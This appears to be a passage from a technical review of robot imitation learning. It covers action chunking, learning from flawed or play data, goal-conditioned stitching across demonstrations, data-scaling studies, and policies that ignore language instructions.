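A fixed delay helped less on Tool Hang, raising success from 28.0% to only 51.6%, compared with 75.2% for chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect like combining several models. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of several different ages, whereas a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised success to 71.8%. This suggests that acting for several steps without a new observation is not essential on this task, although chunking remains a simple way to get most of the benefit.

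Policies may still need chunking even with unlimited demonstrations. In OCBench, Park and Levine trained policies on a constant supply of new demonstrations of two tasks. Step-by-step policies almost always failed, while policies that executed chunks of 25 actions, or half a second of movement, did well. Giving the step-by-step policy a history of recent observations improved its predictions of the demonstrations but could lower its success rate.

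To find out why chunking helped, Park and Levine changed the script so that it made a new random plan at every step. This removed patterns that extend over several steps, which a step-by-step policy cannot reproduce. The gap between the chunked and step-by-step policies narrowed but did not close, so compounding error may account for the rest.

### When a flawed recording helps

A flawed demonstration can teach recovery if it includes situations the policy will meet, and if either its actions there are good or the training method can tell the good actions from the bad.

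A demonstration that includes a mistake and its correction can teach a policy both. Suppose a policy trained on flawless grasps fumbles in 5% of rollouts and never recovers. Another policy learns from operators who fumble in 10% of recordings and then grasp the object again. If it copies their fumbles as well as making its own, it may fumble in 15% of rollouts. It then fails in only 1.5% of rollouts if it recovers nine times out of ten, but in 7.5% if it recovers half the time. The recorded fumbles reduce failures only if the policy recovers from more than two-thirds of all its fumbles. Removing the fumbles from the training data and keeping the corrections would avoid this trade-off, if someone can identify where each fumble ends and its correction begins.

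Direct evidence on how recorded recoveries affect a policy is limited. OCBench's demonstrations include some recoveries, but Park and Levine's main experiments do not isolate their effect. Step-by-step policies failed in those experiments even with recoveries in the data, so a few recorded recoveries do not guarantee a robust policy.

Recordings of aimless activity can also contain useful movements. In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) combined expert demonstrations from a narrow range of starting positions with "play" data, in which people moved objects around without completing the task. They then tested policies over a wider range of starting positions. Play data cover many of these positions, but most of the actions are not directed at any particular goal.

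RISE uses offline reinforcement learning to find the useful actions. It gives every step in the expert data a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0, and gives later rewards less weight. Suppose reaching an expert situation is worth 10 and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%. A play action that leads straight to an expert situation is then worth 9, while one that leaves the robot five steps away is worth about 5.3. The method can therefore favour movements back towards the expert's path, even though nobody has labelled them as corrections.

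RISE draws several candidate actions from a policy cloned on all the data and executes the one with the highest estimated value. This works only if a good action is among the candidates. The exact same situation almost never recurs in robot data, so the cloned policy tends to produce little besides the action recorded in a similar situation, even when a slightly different action would lead back to the expert's path.

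RISE widens the choice of actions in two ways. During training, it penalises the policy for changing its output too abruptly between similar situations. It also copies actions between situations whose camera images have similar features in a pretrained vision network. The policy then gives some probability to actions recorded in neighbouring situations, and RISE uses the value estimates to choose among them.

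The table compares success rates across the wider range of starting positions for tasks with play data. The first three tasks were simulated, and the last two used a real robot.

| Task | Cloning expert data only | Cloning all data | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 18.7% | 0.0% | 50.7% |
| Assembling two pieces | 14.7% | 2.0% | 70.7% |
| Threading | 17.3% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
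| Placing a lampshade | 17.5% | 45.0% | 82.5% |
| Folding cloth | 0.0% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

Plain cloning on the combined data almost always failed in simulation, because it treated aimless movements as examples to follow. It benefited from the play data on the two real tasks, but less than RISE did. On the piece-assembly task, the earlier method ILID reached 43.3% by cloning only the stretches of non-expert data that led to situations found in the expert data. Much of the benefit can therefore come from selecting good actions, without reinforcement learning.

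Widening the choice of actions also mattered with play data. Without it, the offline reinforcement learning method that RISE builds on succeeded only 16.3% of the time on the same task.

Failed and partial attempts gave different results. In simulation, adding them to plain cloning's training data raised success at fitting the square nut from 8% to 34% but made little difference on two other tasks. These recordings at least showed attempts at the task, so more of their actions were worth copying. But on a real furniture-assembly task, adding failures reduced plain cloning's success rate from 25% to zero, while RISE reached 50%.

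A policy's own rollouts can serve the same purpose. Huang and colleagues added successful rollouts to the expert data and failed ones to the non-expert data, then retrained. After two rounds, success rose from 26.3% to 49.0% on piece assembly and from 20% to 60% on the lampshade task. The method required no further human demonstrations, but it still needed each rollout to be labelled as a success or failure.

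Mixing actions from similar situations can harm tasks that need precision, which may be why RISE gained little on threading. Huang and colleagues advise smoothing only where precision is not needed, which may take careful tuning. They also found cases where the expert and non-expert data did not overlap even after smoothing, so the robot could not learn from the recordings how to return to the expert's path.

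## Reaching goals by joining parts of different demonstrations

RISE can learn from aimless play data only because someone has labelled which of the other recordings come from experts. Goal-conditioned cloning doesn't need these labels, because even a failed attempt is an example of how to reach the place where it ended.

### Turning recordings into examples of reaching goals

Ghugare and colleagues describe the usual way of choosing the goals, known as goal relabelling:

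1. Pick a trajectory at random, and one of its steps, with state s and action a.
2. Pick a state g that occurs later in the same trajectory, and label it as the goal.
3. Train the policy to give action a a high probability when it receives s and g.

The training objective is the average of log π(a | s, g), which differs from ordinary cloning only in the extra input, the goal g. To use the policy, someone gives it the state they want as the goal.

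A recording of 100 states contains 4,950 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair can supply a training example of how to get from one to the other. If an operator drops a cup on the table while trying to put it on a shelf, the recording still shows how to get a cup to that spot on the table. Play data supply examples in the same way.

Such an example establishes only that the goal followed the action. It may have followed by luck, as when the dropped cup happens to roll to the table's edge. It may also have followed by a long detour. By Bayes' rule, the policy that best fits the relabelled data is

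π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) × P(g | s, a)

Here β is the demonstrators' mix of actions in state s, and P is the chance that step 2 picks g as the goal after that action. Suppose 80% of trajectories go left at a junction and reach a door after ten steps, while 20% go right and reach it after two. If the trajectories are equally long and step 2 picks every later state equally often, the policy goes left 80% of the time. If it always takes its most probable action, it never uses the short route.

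Favouring nearer states as training goals helps a little. In their analysis, Ghugare and colleagues pick a state k steps ahead with probability proportional to γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the policy at the junction still takes the detour 79% of the time. With γ = 0.8, it does so 40% of the time, but the average training goal is only about five steps away, so the policy is rarely trained to reach distant ones.

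### Two states that never occur together

Detours are a matter of choosing between recorded routes. Stitching is harder because nobody has recorded the whole route. Ghugare and colleagues illustrate it with five states and two actions, up and right. State 3 is in the middle, with 1 to its left, 2 below it, 4 to its right and 5 above it. One demonstrator always goes up from 2 through 3 to 5, and the other always goes right from 1 through 3 to 4. Relabelling their recordings gives these examples:

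| State | Recorded action | Goals that occur with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | up | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | right | 4 |
| 3 | up | 5 |

To get from state 2 to state 4, the policy should go up and then right. The data contain both moves, but no trajectory contains both states. The rules "in state 2, go up" and "for goal 4, go right" both fit every example, so a network could learn either. The first would work, but the second would fail at the first step.

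As in the kitchen and garden example, more recordings from the same two demonstrators would not include the missing pair, because neither ever goes from state 2 to state 4.

Blending the demonstrators' behaviour produces the missing pair. A policy cloned from the pooled data without goals goes up or right equally often at state 3, so from state 2 it reaches state 4 in half of its runs. Ghugare and colleagues define stitching by the difference between the training pairs, which individual demonstrators produce, and the test pairs, which the blended policy produces. Offline reinforcement learning can solve the example by passing value back from state 4 through state 3 to state 2.

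They also trained Decision Transformer on a small grid of this kind. This network predicts the next action from a target, here the goal, and a short history of states and actions. Of ten training runs with different random seeds, three produced a policy that reached the unseen goal. Those three policies always went up from the starting state, whatever the goal, which happened to be the right action for this one. The seven that failed always went right for that goal, whatever the state. When the researchers varied the demonstrators' choices so that the right action at the start depended on the goal, the shortcut of always going up no longer worked, and all ten runs failed. On a slightly larger grid, the same change cut the number of successful runs from ten to none.

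### Why earlier maze tests missed the problem

Cloning methods had done well on the mazes of D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets designed partly to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used in the test already occurred together in the training data. The recorded agent's direction also depended largely on its position, so a policy could often choose the correct action without using the goal. In the top row of the smallest maze, for example, the agent always moved right.

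They therefore recorded new data in the same mazes. Each demonstrator travelled between random points in its own region, which overlapped only slightly with the others. The policy was then tested on trips from one region to another. It controlled either a rolling ball or an ant-like walking robot, in three mazes of increasing size.

Decision Transformer did poorly on the new tests, as did RvS, a simpler network that takes no history as input. Increasing the data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely improved Decision Transformer's results in the ball mazes, and adding layers had no effect. These results agree with the argument from the five-state example, though the networks were small by current standards, with three layers in the standard version.

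### Supplying the missing pairs

If the data lack certain pairs, one remedy is to construct them. Ghugare and colleagues call theirs temporal data augmentation:

1. Before training, group all the recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Draw a training example (s, a, g) in the usual way.
3. Half of the time, pick another state w at random from the same cluster as g.
4. Replace g with a state that occurs after w in w's own trajectory.
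5. Train the policy on s, a and the new goal.

In the five-state example, step 2 might draw state 2, the action "up" and the goal 3. State 3 also occurs in the other demonstrator's trajectory, where state 4 follows it. The new example pairs state 2 and the action "up" with the goal 4, a combination missing from the original data.

The change takes about five lines of code. It raised RvS's success rate on five of the six maze tasks and on all four tasks with image observations. The largest improvement across the experiments was 2.5-fold.

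The method depends on measuring which states are near each other. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance between the lists of numbers describing the states, or between pixel values when the states were images. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close by this measure even if the walk between them is long, so the method can create examples that steer the policy into the wall. Grouping states by map position alone improved the results further, but this requires knowing which of the numbers matter.

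*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this problem. In the medium-sized ball maze, a Decision Transformer with temporal augmentation could reach the goal, but its paths often crossed walls.

Distance also limits the method because each replacement of the goal corresponds to one switch between demonstrators. A trip that joins eight recordings needs seven switches, which the augmented examples do not cover directly.

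### Evidence that ordinary training can stitch

The 2021 paper that introduced Decision Transformer reported that the model could stitch together parts of different demonstrations. In one example, the model learned from random walks over a graph, a set of points joined by links, and then produced shortest paths. Its input included a target total reward, and shorter paths earned higher rewards.

Unlike the five-state data, random walks include every route if there are enough long walks, because the walker chooses a link at random at every point. If each point has three links, a particular three-step path occurs in about one in 27 walks from its starting point. The network still has to pick out the short paths rather than copy the average detour, but it doesn't have to combine a start with a goal that never followed it in the data. Researchers call both of these abilities stitching, but Ghugare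 and colleagues treat them as separate.

A stronger challenge comes from *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025). Temporal-difference learning updates the estimated value of a state from the estimate for the next state, so value can pass between trajectories. Monte Carlo learning, like goal relabelling, uses only what happened later in the same trajectory. The usual view is that only temporal-difference learning can stitch.

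The researchers tested both in a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. In one test on a six-by-six grid, agents trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a temporal-difference agent succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo agents did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even the temporal-difference agent never succeeded. It would carry one box to the final quarter while others were still behind, which produced arrangements it had never seen.

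Another test used a five-by-five grid with three boxes. During training, one box was already in place, but in the test the agent had to move all three. Every arrangement of boxes could occur in training, so only the combination of start and goal was new. Most of the Monte Carlo agents succeeded only slightly less often than in training. Replacing a two-layer value network with a much larger one reduced the drop in success for both kinds of learning.

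These results show that stitching does not require temporal-difference learning. A large network may represent similar situations in similar ways, and so apply what it learned in one to another. But the agents in these experiments collected 500 million steps of their own experience and learned to estimate values, whereas a cloned policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The results therefore do not conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that a deeper Decision Transformer stitched no better.

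### Making distant goals look familiar

Later work has tried to make cloning better at stitching without replacing it with full offline reinforcement learning. Much of it uses OGBench, a set of simulated tasks for learning to reach goals from fixed data. Its stitching datasets contain trips of at most four maze cells, while the tests require longer ones.

In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) change how the network represents goals. A representation is the list of numbers the network converts a state into. If states 3 and 4 in the five-state example have similar representations, a policy in state 2 with goal 4 will behave as if the goal were 3, and go up. Once it reaches state 3, it can use what it learned from demonstrations that went from there to goal 4.

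A second training task is meant to make the representations of states on the same route resemble each other. The network has to predict the representation of a later state in the same trajectory from the recorded action and the representation of the current state. The gap between the two states is random and averages 100 steps in tasks without camera images. A second predictor works backwards, from the later state to the earlier one.

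Across eight tasks, this raised the average success rate from 26% to 35%. A simpler version that predicts only the next state left the average at 26%. The table gives results for the mazes in which the policy receives exact positions. In the hierarchical version, one policy picks a subgoal 25 steps ahead and another moves towards it. HIQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, uses a similar pair of policies.

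| Robot and maze | Plain cloning | With self-prediction | Hierarchical, with self-prediction | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 45% | 58% | 76% | 94% |
| Ant, large | 3% | 19% | 29% | 67% |
| Humanoid, medium | 29% | 51% | 61% | 88% |
| Humanoid, large | 6% | 13% | 21% | 28% |

The reported gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried four strengths of the extra task in each environment and reported the best. They also tested goals at increasing distances along the route. Every method succeeded less often once the goal was more than four cells away, but success fell most slowly with self-prediction. In an even larger maze, called giant, no method reached the most distant goals, which can require joining about eight trajectories.

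### Asking for the action most likely to succeed

Lei and colleagues keep the relabelled data but give the policy a third input, an estimate Q of how likely an action is to lead to the goal. One network first learns Q from the recordings, and the policy then learns to predict actions from the state, the goal and Q. A further output learns to predict the highest Q available in each situation. After training, the policy receives this highest value as its third input, which should make it choose the most promising action.

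To learn the highest value instead of the average, they penalise errors unevenly:

loss = |m − 1(Q < Q̂)| × (Q − Q̂)²

Here Q̂ is the prediction, and 1(Q < Q̂) equals 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. With m = 0.9, the loss penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If two equally common actions have values of 0.2 and 0.8, the best prediction is 0.74 instead of the average, 0.5. As m approaches 1, the prediction approaches 0.8.

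It is less clear why this should produce stitching. In an example much like the five-state one, Lei and colleagues give the correct first action a Q of one half, which is its value under the blended policy. But their estimator learns from goals reached later in the same trajectory, so its estimate would be zero. If the method joins trajectories, it is probably because the network gives similar outputs for similar states, as in the Monte Carlo experiments with boxes.

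The method beat both plain cloning and temporal augmentation in every size of Ghugare and colleagues' ball mazes. Lei and colleagues do not report OGBench results, but on D4RL's six ant-maze datasets they tested a version that aims for high reward. It scored 316 out of a possible 600, compared with 126 for Decision Transformer and 432 for IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method. On one dataset from each size of maze, it scored 80 (small), 49 (medium) and 38 (large), while IQL scored 84, 79 and 54. The D4RL datasets contain many of the pairs used in testing, so these results are weaker evidence of stitching than those from the rebuilt mazes.

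### Imagining goals beyond the end of a recording

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported gains on OGBench's ball mazes. Like temporal augmentation, its method pairs recorded states and actions with new goals. But it takes those goals from a generative model that can cross several trajectories, so it needs no clusters and has no fixed limit on the number of switches between trajectories.

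A geometric horizon model takes a state and an action and generates a state that might follow at some random later time. In the ball mazes, the average gap is 500 steps, far longer than a single recorded trip. The model learns from three kinds of target:

- In 0.2% of cases, the target is the next recorded state.
- In 20%, it is a state about 100 steps later in the same trajectory.
- In 80%, training jumps to such a later state and uses what the model itself predicts from there.

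The third kind makes stitching possible because the model's prediction from the later state draws on all the recordings that passed nearby and took a similar action, including those that went on to places the current trajectory never reached. The second kind keeps the predictions tied to real data. An earlier training method without it would take only 0.2% of its targets from recordings at this range, and the rest from the model's own predictions.

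The policy then trains on an equal mix of recorded and generated goals. Lawson and colleagues tested it in four ball mazes. They first recorded the data again because the ball often sat idle at its goal in the original recordings. In the teleport maze, certain cells send the ball to a random exit.

| Training method | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goal-conditioned cloning | 55% | 26% | 0% | 44% |
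| Adding generated goals from within one trajectory | 70% | 28% | 0% | 48% |
| Adding goals from a step-by-step simulation | 94% | 51% | 0% | 40% |
| Adding goals from the geometric horizon model | 99% | 97% | 54% | 66% |
| QRL (offline reinforcement learning) | 88% | 89% | 54% | 2% |

Average success rose from 31% with plain cloning to 79%, compared with 50% for temporal augmentation. Generating more goals of the kind already in the data hardly helped in the larger mazes, which again suggests that the missing pairs matter more than the number of examples. The step-by-step simulation worked well over short distances but failed in the giant maze because its errors accumulated.

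The generated goals also helped contrastive reinforcement learning, one of the Monte Carlo methods that had done well at moving an extra box. On these mazes it averaged only 4% without the generated goals and 36% with them. Its ability to stitch in the box experiments evidently did not carry over to learning from a fixed set of short trips.

Even perfect generated goals would not remove every detour. Lawson and colleagues prove that training on them amounts to one round of improvement over the demonstrators' blended behaviour. The trained policy favours actions that are more likely to lead to the goal, but it also still favours actions the demonstrators took often. Offline reinforcement learning can repeat such rounds and move further from the demonstrators' habits.

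The approach also worked for tasks that involve moving objects. Each recording in a new set showed a single step, such as placing one cube or pressing one button, and the test required several steps in a row. Plain cloning succeeded 13% of the time, and adding generated goals raised this to 52%. Cloning from the original, longer recordings reached 44%.

Progress is much smaller when the policy has only a camera view of a large maze. In OGBench's large visual ant maze, standard cloning succeeded 24% of the time, self-prediction 26%, hierarchical self-prediction 31% and generated goals 28%, so no method came close to solving it. In the medium visual maze, hierarchical self-prediction and generated goals both reached 84%, compared with 67% for standard cloning. These results come from separate experiments with different network designs, so small differences between methods mean little.

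## Transfer to unseen scenes, objects and instructions

The goal-reaching policies described so far worked in the same mazes and on the same tables as their demonstrators. A home robot will also encounter rooms, objects and requests that no demonstration contains. Stitching cannot help with a new room, because no demonstration was recorded there. The policy has to rely on features the room shares with those in the demonstrations. Whether it can do so depends on how much the demonstrations varied and whether the scene and the task varied independently.

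### More places or more demonstrations

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much data a policy needs to do one task in any room, with any object of the right kind. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which people could carry from place to place without a robot. They then trained a diffusion policy on the demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot.

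The study focused on two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a drink bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad. For each task, the researchers recorded 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They made 120 demonstrations for every object, place or pair. They trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations for each.

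A tester ran the policies with new objects, in new places, or both, and gave each step of the task up to three points. A policy's score was the share of the available points it earned. To keep the comparison fair, the tester ran the policies in random order from the same starting positions.

With 8 training objects, policies for both tasks scored above 0.8 on new objects, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New places were harder. When there were few of either, adding places raised the score less than adding objects did. In all three series, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

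1 − S = β × Xᵅ

Here S is the score, X is the number of training objects, places or pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. Since α is negative, every doubling of X shrinks the shortfall by the same proportion. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 with new objects in new places would take 1,191 pairs. A policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, so each halving of the shortfall would take nearly four times as many pairs. The prediction is a long extrapolation from a fit to only six points, which are too few to show whether the shortfall levels off before reaching zero. Lin and colleagues did not test it.

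Adding demonstrations of the same pairs soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more places still raised the score. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16.

A likely reason is that 50 demonstrations in one kitchen cover most positions of the bottle and mug there. Another 50 show the same table, lighting and bottle, so a policy that estimates distances from the edge of that table will still predict the demonstrated movements well. On demonstrations from a second kitchen, the same rule predicts the wrong movements, and training corrects it.

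Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording in as many places as possible, with a different object and about 50 demonstrations in each. To test this, four people spent an afternoon recording two more tasks in 32 places. In eight new places with new objects, the resulting policies folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%.

Generalisation depended on the vision network as well as on varied demonstrations. The policies processed camera images with DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. On the pouring task, they scored 0.90 when DINOv2 was trained further on the demonstrations, 0.03 when the same network started without pretraining, and zero when the pretrained network stayed fixed. Larger vision networks did better, with scores of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 for three sizes, but enlarging the part that generates actions did not help. Demonstrations from thirty-two places may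 be enough only if the vision network has already learned from many other images what objects look like.

The study leaves data quality to future work. It advises data collectors to standardise how they do a task and how long they take, to keep conflicting strategies out of the data. The limit of 50 demonstrations per pair therefore applies to fairly consistent recordings. With less consistent operators, it may take more demonstrations in each place to average out the differences.

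### Cloning on unseen game levels

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison that does include flawed data. It uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so researchers can always test on new ones. For each game, the researchers recorded a million steps on 200 levels, played by programs that had learned by playing, and tested on 100 other levels. They compared plain cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods and two transformer networks, one of them Decision Transformer.

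Cloning from expert data scored highest on both the training levels and new ones. Half of the data was then replaced with play by an earlier version of the expert that scored half as much. This should favour offline reinforcement learning, which can use the recorded rewards to tell good actions from bad. When trained and tested on the same single level, offline reinforcement learning did match or beat cloning on most games. With 200 training levels, however, cloning again scored higher on both the training levels and new ones.

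On the mixed data, all the methods' performance fell by about the same amount from training levels to new ones. Cloning's advantage on new levels therefore came mainly from learning the 200 training levels better. With expert data, the transformers did almost as well as cloning on the training levels but clearly worse on new ones. No method trained on recordings matched the programs that learned by playing.

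Adding more training levels again helped more than adding more data per level. Mediratta and colleagues kept the expert data at a million steps but raised the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000, so the average fell from 5,000 steps per level to ten. Scores on new levels rose considerably, while scores on the training levels hardly changed. Recording ten times as many steps on the same 200 levels raised both scores slightly and left the gap between them almost as wide.

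However, the researchers trained new demonstrators for each number of levels. Demonstrators that had practised on more levels may have played in a way that carries over better, which would account for part of the gain. Still, Lin and colleagues found a similar trend in robot experiments with human demonstrators.

The researchers also tested unseen instructions in WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products. The policy reads a request, such as one for a blue electric foot grinder under 50 dollars, and must find and buy a suitable product. After training on 452 human demonstrations, cloning had a higher average score and success rate on new requests than the two offline reinforcement learning methods tested.

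Longer training made all three methods much better at the training requests but eventually worse at new ones. Park and Levine did not find this harm from overfitting in their simulated robot tasks. Their rollouts came from the same range of scenes as the demonstrations, so a memorised movement often suited the new situation, whereas a memorised purchase is of little use when the customer wants something else.

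### Why offline reinforcement learning did no better

Mediratta and colleagues believe that offline reinforcement learning is too cautious. Its methods avoid actions that the data do not cover, because the data do not show how much reward those actions bring. In a new level, where most situations are unfamiliar, this may lead to poor default behaviour. A cloned policy instead does what the demonstrator did in the most similar situation in its training data.

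Many offline reinforcement learning (RL) methods deliberately underestimate the value of actions, especially those that the data cover poorly. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the size of this underestimate matters less than whether it is the same in situations that call for the same behaviour.

Their example is a simulated arm with two joints, whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart. In the test, it can sit anywhere on it. Rotating the whole picture does not change which joint movements are right, so a policy that learns to ignore the rotation will work everywhere. But if the recordings happen to include a certain movement at one of the four points and not at another, the estimated values will differ between the two points for no good reason, and the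 network may extend this false pattern to new positions.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks and tasks with this kind of symmetry, even an enormous underestimate need not harm performance in new positions. The underestimate must be the same across the matching situations, and the best action must keep a large enough lead over the others. They also prove that a much milder but uneven underestimate does worse in some cases.

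Simulations with ordinary networks gave the same result. Performance stayed close to optimal with an even underestimate of ten times the highest possible reward, but it fell as uneven underestimates grew. Training the policy to act alike in rotated copies of the same situation improved two offline methods more than adding rotated copies to the dataset did. This evidence comes from one simple arm, and game levels have no such exact symmetry, so uneven coverage is a plausible but unproven explanation for the Procgen results.

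Two small replications, both bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, suggest that much of the difficulty lies in learning the training tasks. In both, an agent has to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms. Tarazona Rodriguez (2024), in *Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that cloning beat IQL, one of the methods in the Procgen study, with every kind of data from expert to fully random. But IQL also did badly on its training tasks. Geist (2024), in *Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that another method, SAC, rarely reached the goal by itself. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the recorded actions brought its performance on new tasks close to that of plain cloning.

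Geist's results also suggest that perfect demonstrations can be too narrow. A policy cloned from them earned the full reward of 1.0 on its training tasks but averaged only 0.3 from new starting positions and 0.2 with new walls or goals. When half of the recorded actions came from a half-trained agent, these averages were 0.4 and 0.25. That agent strays off the shortest path, so its recordings cover more of the rooms. However, the mixed dataset also contained twice as many episodes, and Tarazona Rodriguez found expert data slightly better than an even mix for cloning. Results in these tests depended heavily on the random seed, so they do not show which kind of data is better.

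An agent can stray only through rooms that exist in the training tasks. In Tarazona Rodriguez's tests, cloned policies earned 10% to 20% less reward with new walls or goals than from new starting positions, whatever data they had learned from.

### When the scene gives away the task

Policies that do many tasks receive a written instruction along with the camera images. They often ignore it.

Suppose that every demonstration in a blue kitchen shows a robot putting a cup on a shelf, and every demonstration in a white kitchen shows it wiping a table. The colour of the walls then identifies the task. Write v for the image and ℓ for the instruction. In data like these,

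π(a | v, ℓ) = π(a | v)

for every recorded example, so a policy that ignores the instruction can predict the actions as well as one that reads it. If someone in the blue kitchen then asks the robot to wipe the table, it may reach for the cup. Ghugare and colleagues' five-state example had the same ambiguity, with two rules that both fitted all the data.

The ambiguity shrinks if some recordings break the pattern. The table shows how much using the instruction improves a policy's training objective at a moment when the image could belong to either task.

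| Share of blue-kitchen demonstrations that show the cup task | Average gain in log-probability from reading the instruction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The image rarely leaves the task open. Once the arm is moving towards the cup, the image alone shows which task is under way. If the choice is open in only 10 of a recording's 200 frames, the gain from using the instruction, even with an equal split between two tasks, is 0.69 × 10/200, or about 0.03 nats per frame. Small improvements in predicting the arm's movement can easily outweigh that gain.

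Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, attribute the failure partly to this imbalance, since a recording contains hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction. They also attribute it to how engineers build current robot policies. A vision-language model pretrained on images and text passes information to a second network, the action expert, which generates the movements. The action expert starts with random weights. According to Xu and colleagues, it quickly learns to choose movements from the image alone, and the resulting training signal damages the language model's ability to interpret instructions.

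Their remedy starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π(a | v) × P(ℓ | v, a)

The factor π(a | v) describes which movements are plausible in the scene, and P(ℓ | v, a) describes how well the instruction fits each of them. Training follows the same division:

1. Train the action expert on images and movements only, without instructions, while the vision-language model stays fixed.
2. Add the instructions and train the action expert further, with or without adjusting the vision-language model.

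Training begins with a policy that takes no instructions as input. This is meant to teach the action expert the range of sensible movements first, so that the instruction only has to select among them.

Xu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks. One change swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction. The other keeps the scene but changes the instruction to name a different object in it. Replaying a training movement fails in both cases. The table gives success rates averaged over four groups of tasks.

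| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, vision-language model fixed | 20% | 18% |
| APT, both networks trained together | 27% | 28% |

π0.5 prevents its action expert from altering the vision-language model. This helped it find objects that had moved, but it almost never went to a newly named one. LangForce trains the policy to make its movements depend more strongly on the instruction, and it had the opposite weakness. Only the two-stage version with both networks trained together beat all the other policies on both tests, and even it failed in nearly three-quarters of attempts.

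In a separate simulated pick-and-place test, Xu and colleagues trained the same network with and without the first stage, which isolates that stage's effect. Including it raised success from 56% to 84% with unseen objects, from 66% to 92% with unseen containers, and from 34% to 58% with unseen objects in unseen surroundings. With familiar objects, success rose only from 88% to 98%.

Training methods can weaken the shortcut, but its source is the data. Developers build large collections of robot data by merging many smaller datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that these collections lead to shortcuts because each dataset varies little within itself and because the datasets differ greatly from one another, which it calls fragmentation. For example, one laboratory might record only cup tasks on a wooden table, and another only drawer tasks on a white one. Merging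 the two datasets doubles the number of tables and types of task, but each table still appears with only one type. Adding a third laboratory with its own table and type of task would not break that link.

The advice to record in as many places as possible therefore needs qualifying when a policy learns several tasks. Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so there was no instruction to ignore. With several tasks, each place should be used to record more than one task, and different tasks should share some places. Chen and colleagues' experiment on a real arm supports this, because recording contrasting layouts and training on them together raised success without extra demonstrations.

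### Unseen tasks for a policy with very varied data

In April 2026, the robotics company Physical Intelligence released a policy trained on a much wider range of data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, failed attempts, rollouts of earlier policies, videos of people and material from the web. The policy received labels for the speed and quality of each robot recording.

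The researchers tested whether π0.7 followed instructions or just repeated the behaviour in its training data. They did this by giving it instructions that reversed the recorded tasks. In the recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In one test, the robot was told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In another, it was told to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though the researchers had only collected data of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better on both tests than the company's earlier policies, which struggled.

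On the microwave task, success depended on another network that generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the policy then tries to match. That network had learned from many web images and videos as well as robot data, so it could generate an image of food going into the fridge even though the task's own recordings never showed this. At least on this task, the ability to go against the habit came partly from data other than robot demonstrations.

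The policy could also do some short tasks for which nobody had collected robot data. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a rice cooker, wiped a pair of headphones and spun a desk fan. Longer tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, were too complex for a single instruction, but the robot could do them when a person gave it one step at a time, for example "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these coaching sessions, without recording new movements, to train a network that gives the instructions itself. It guided the robot roughly as well as the human coach.

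To test whether variety was responsible, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. The version without the diverse data did substantially worse on the unseen short tasks they tried. Both versions had the same amount of data, so the difference must come from what the recordings contained. The number of tasks may be only part of the cause, since recordings with diverse tasks may also show more varied objects and places. The researchers say diversity is hard to isolate cleanly in such a large dataset.

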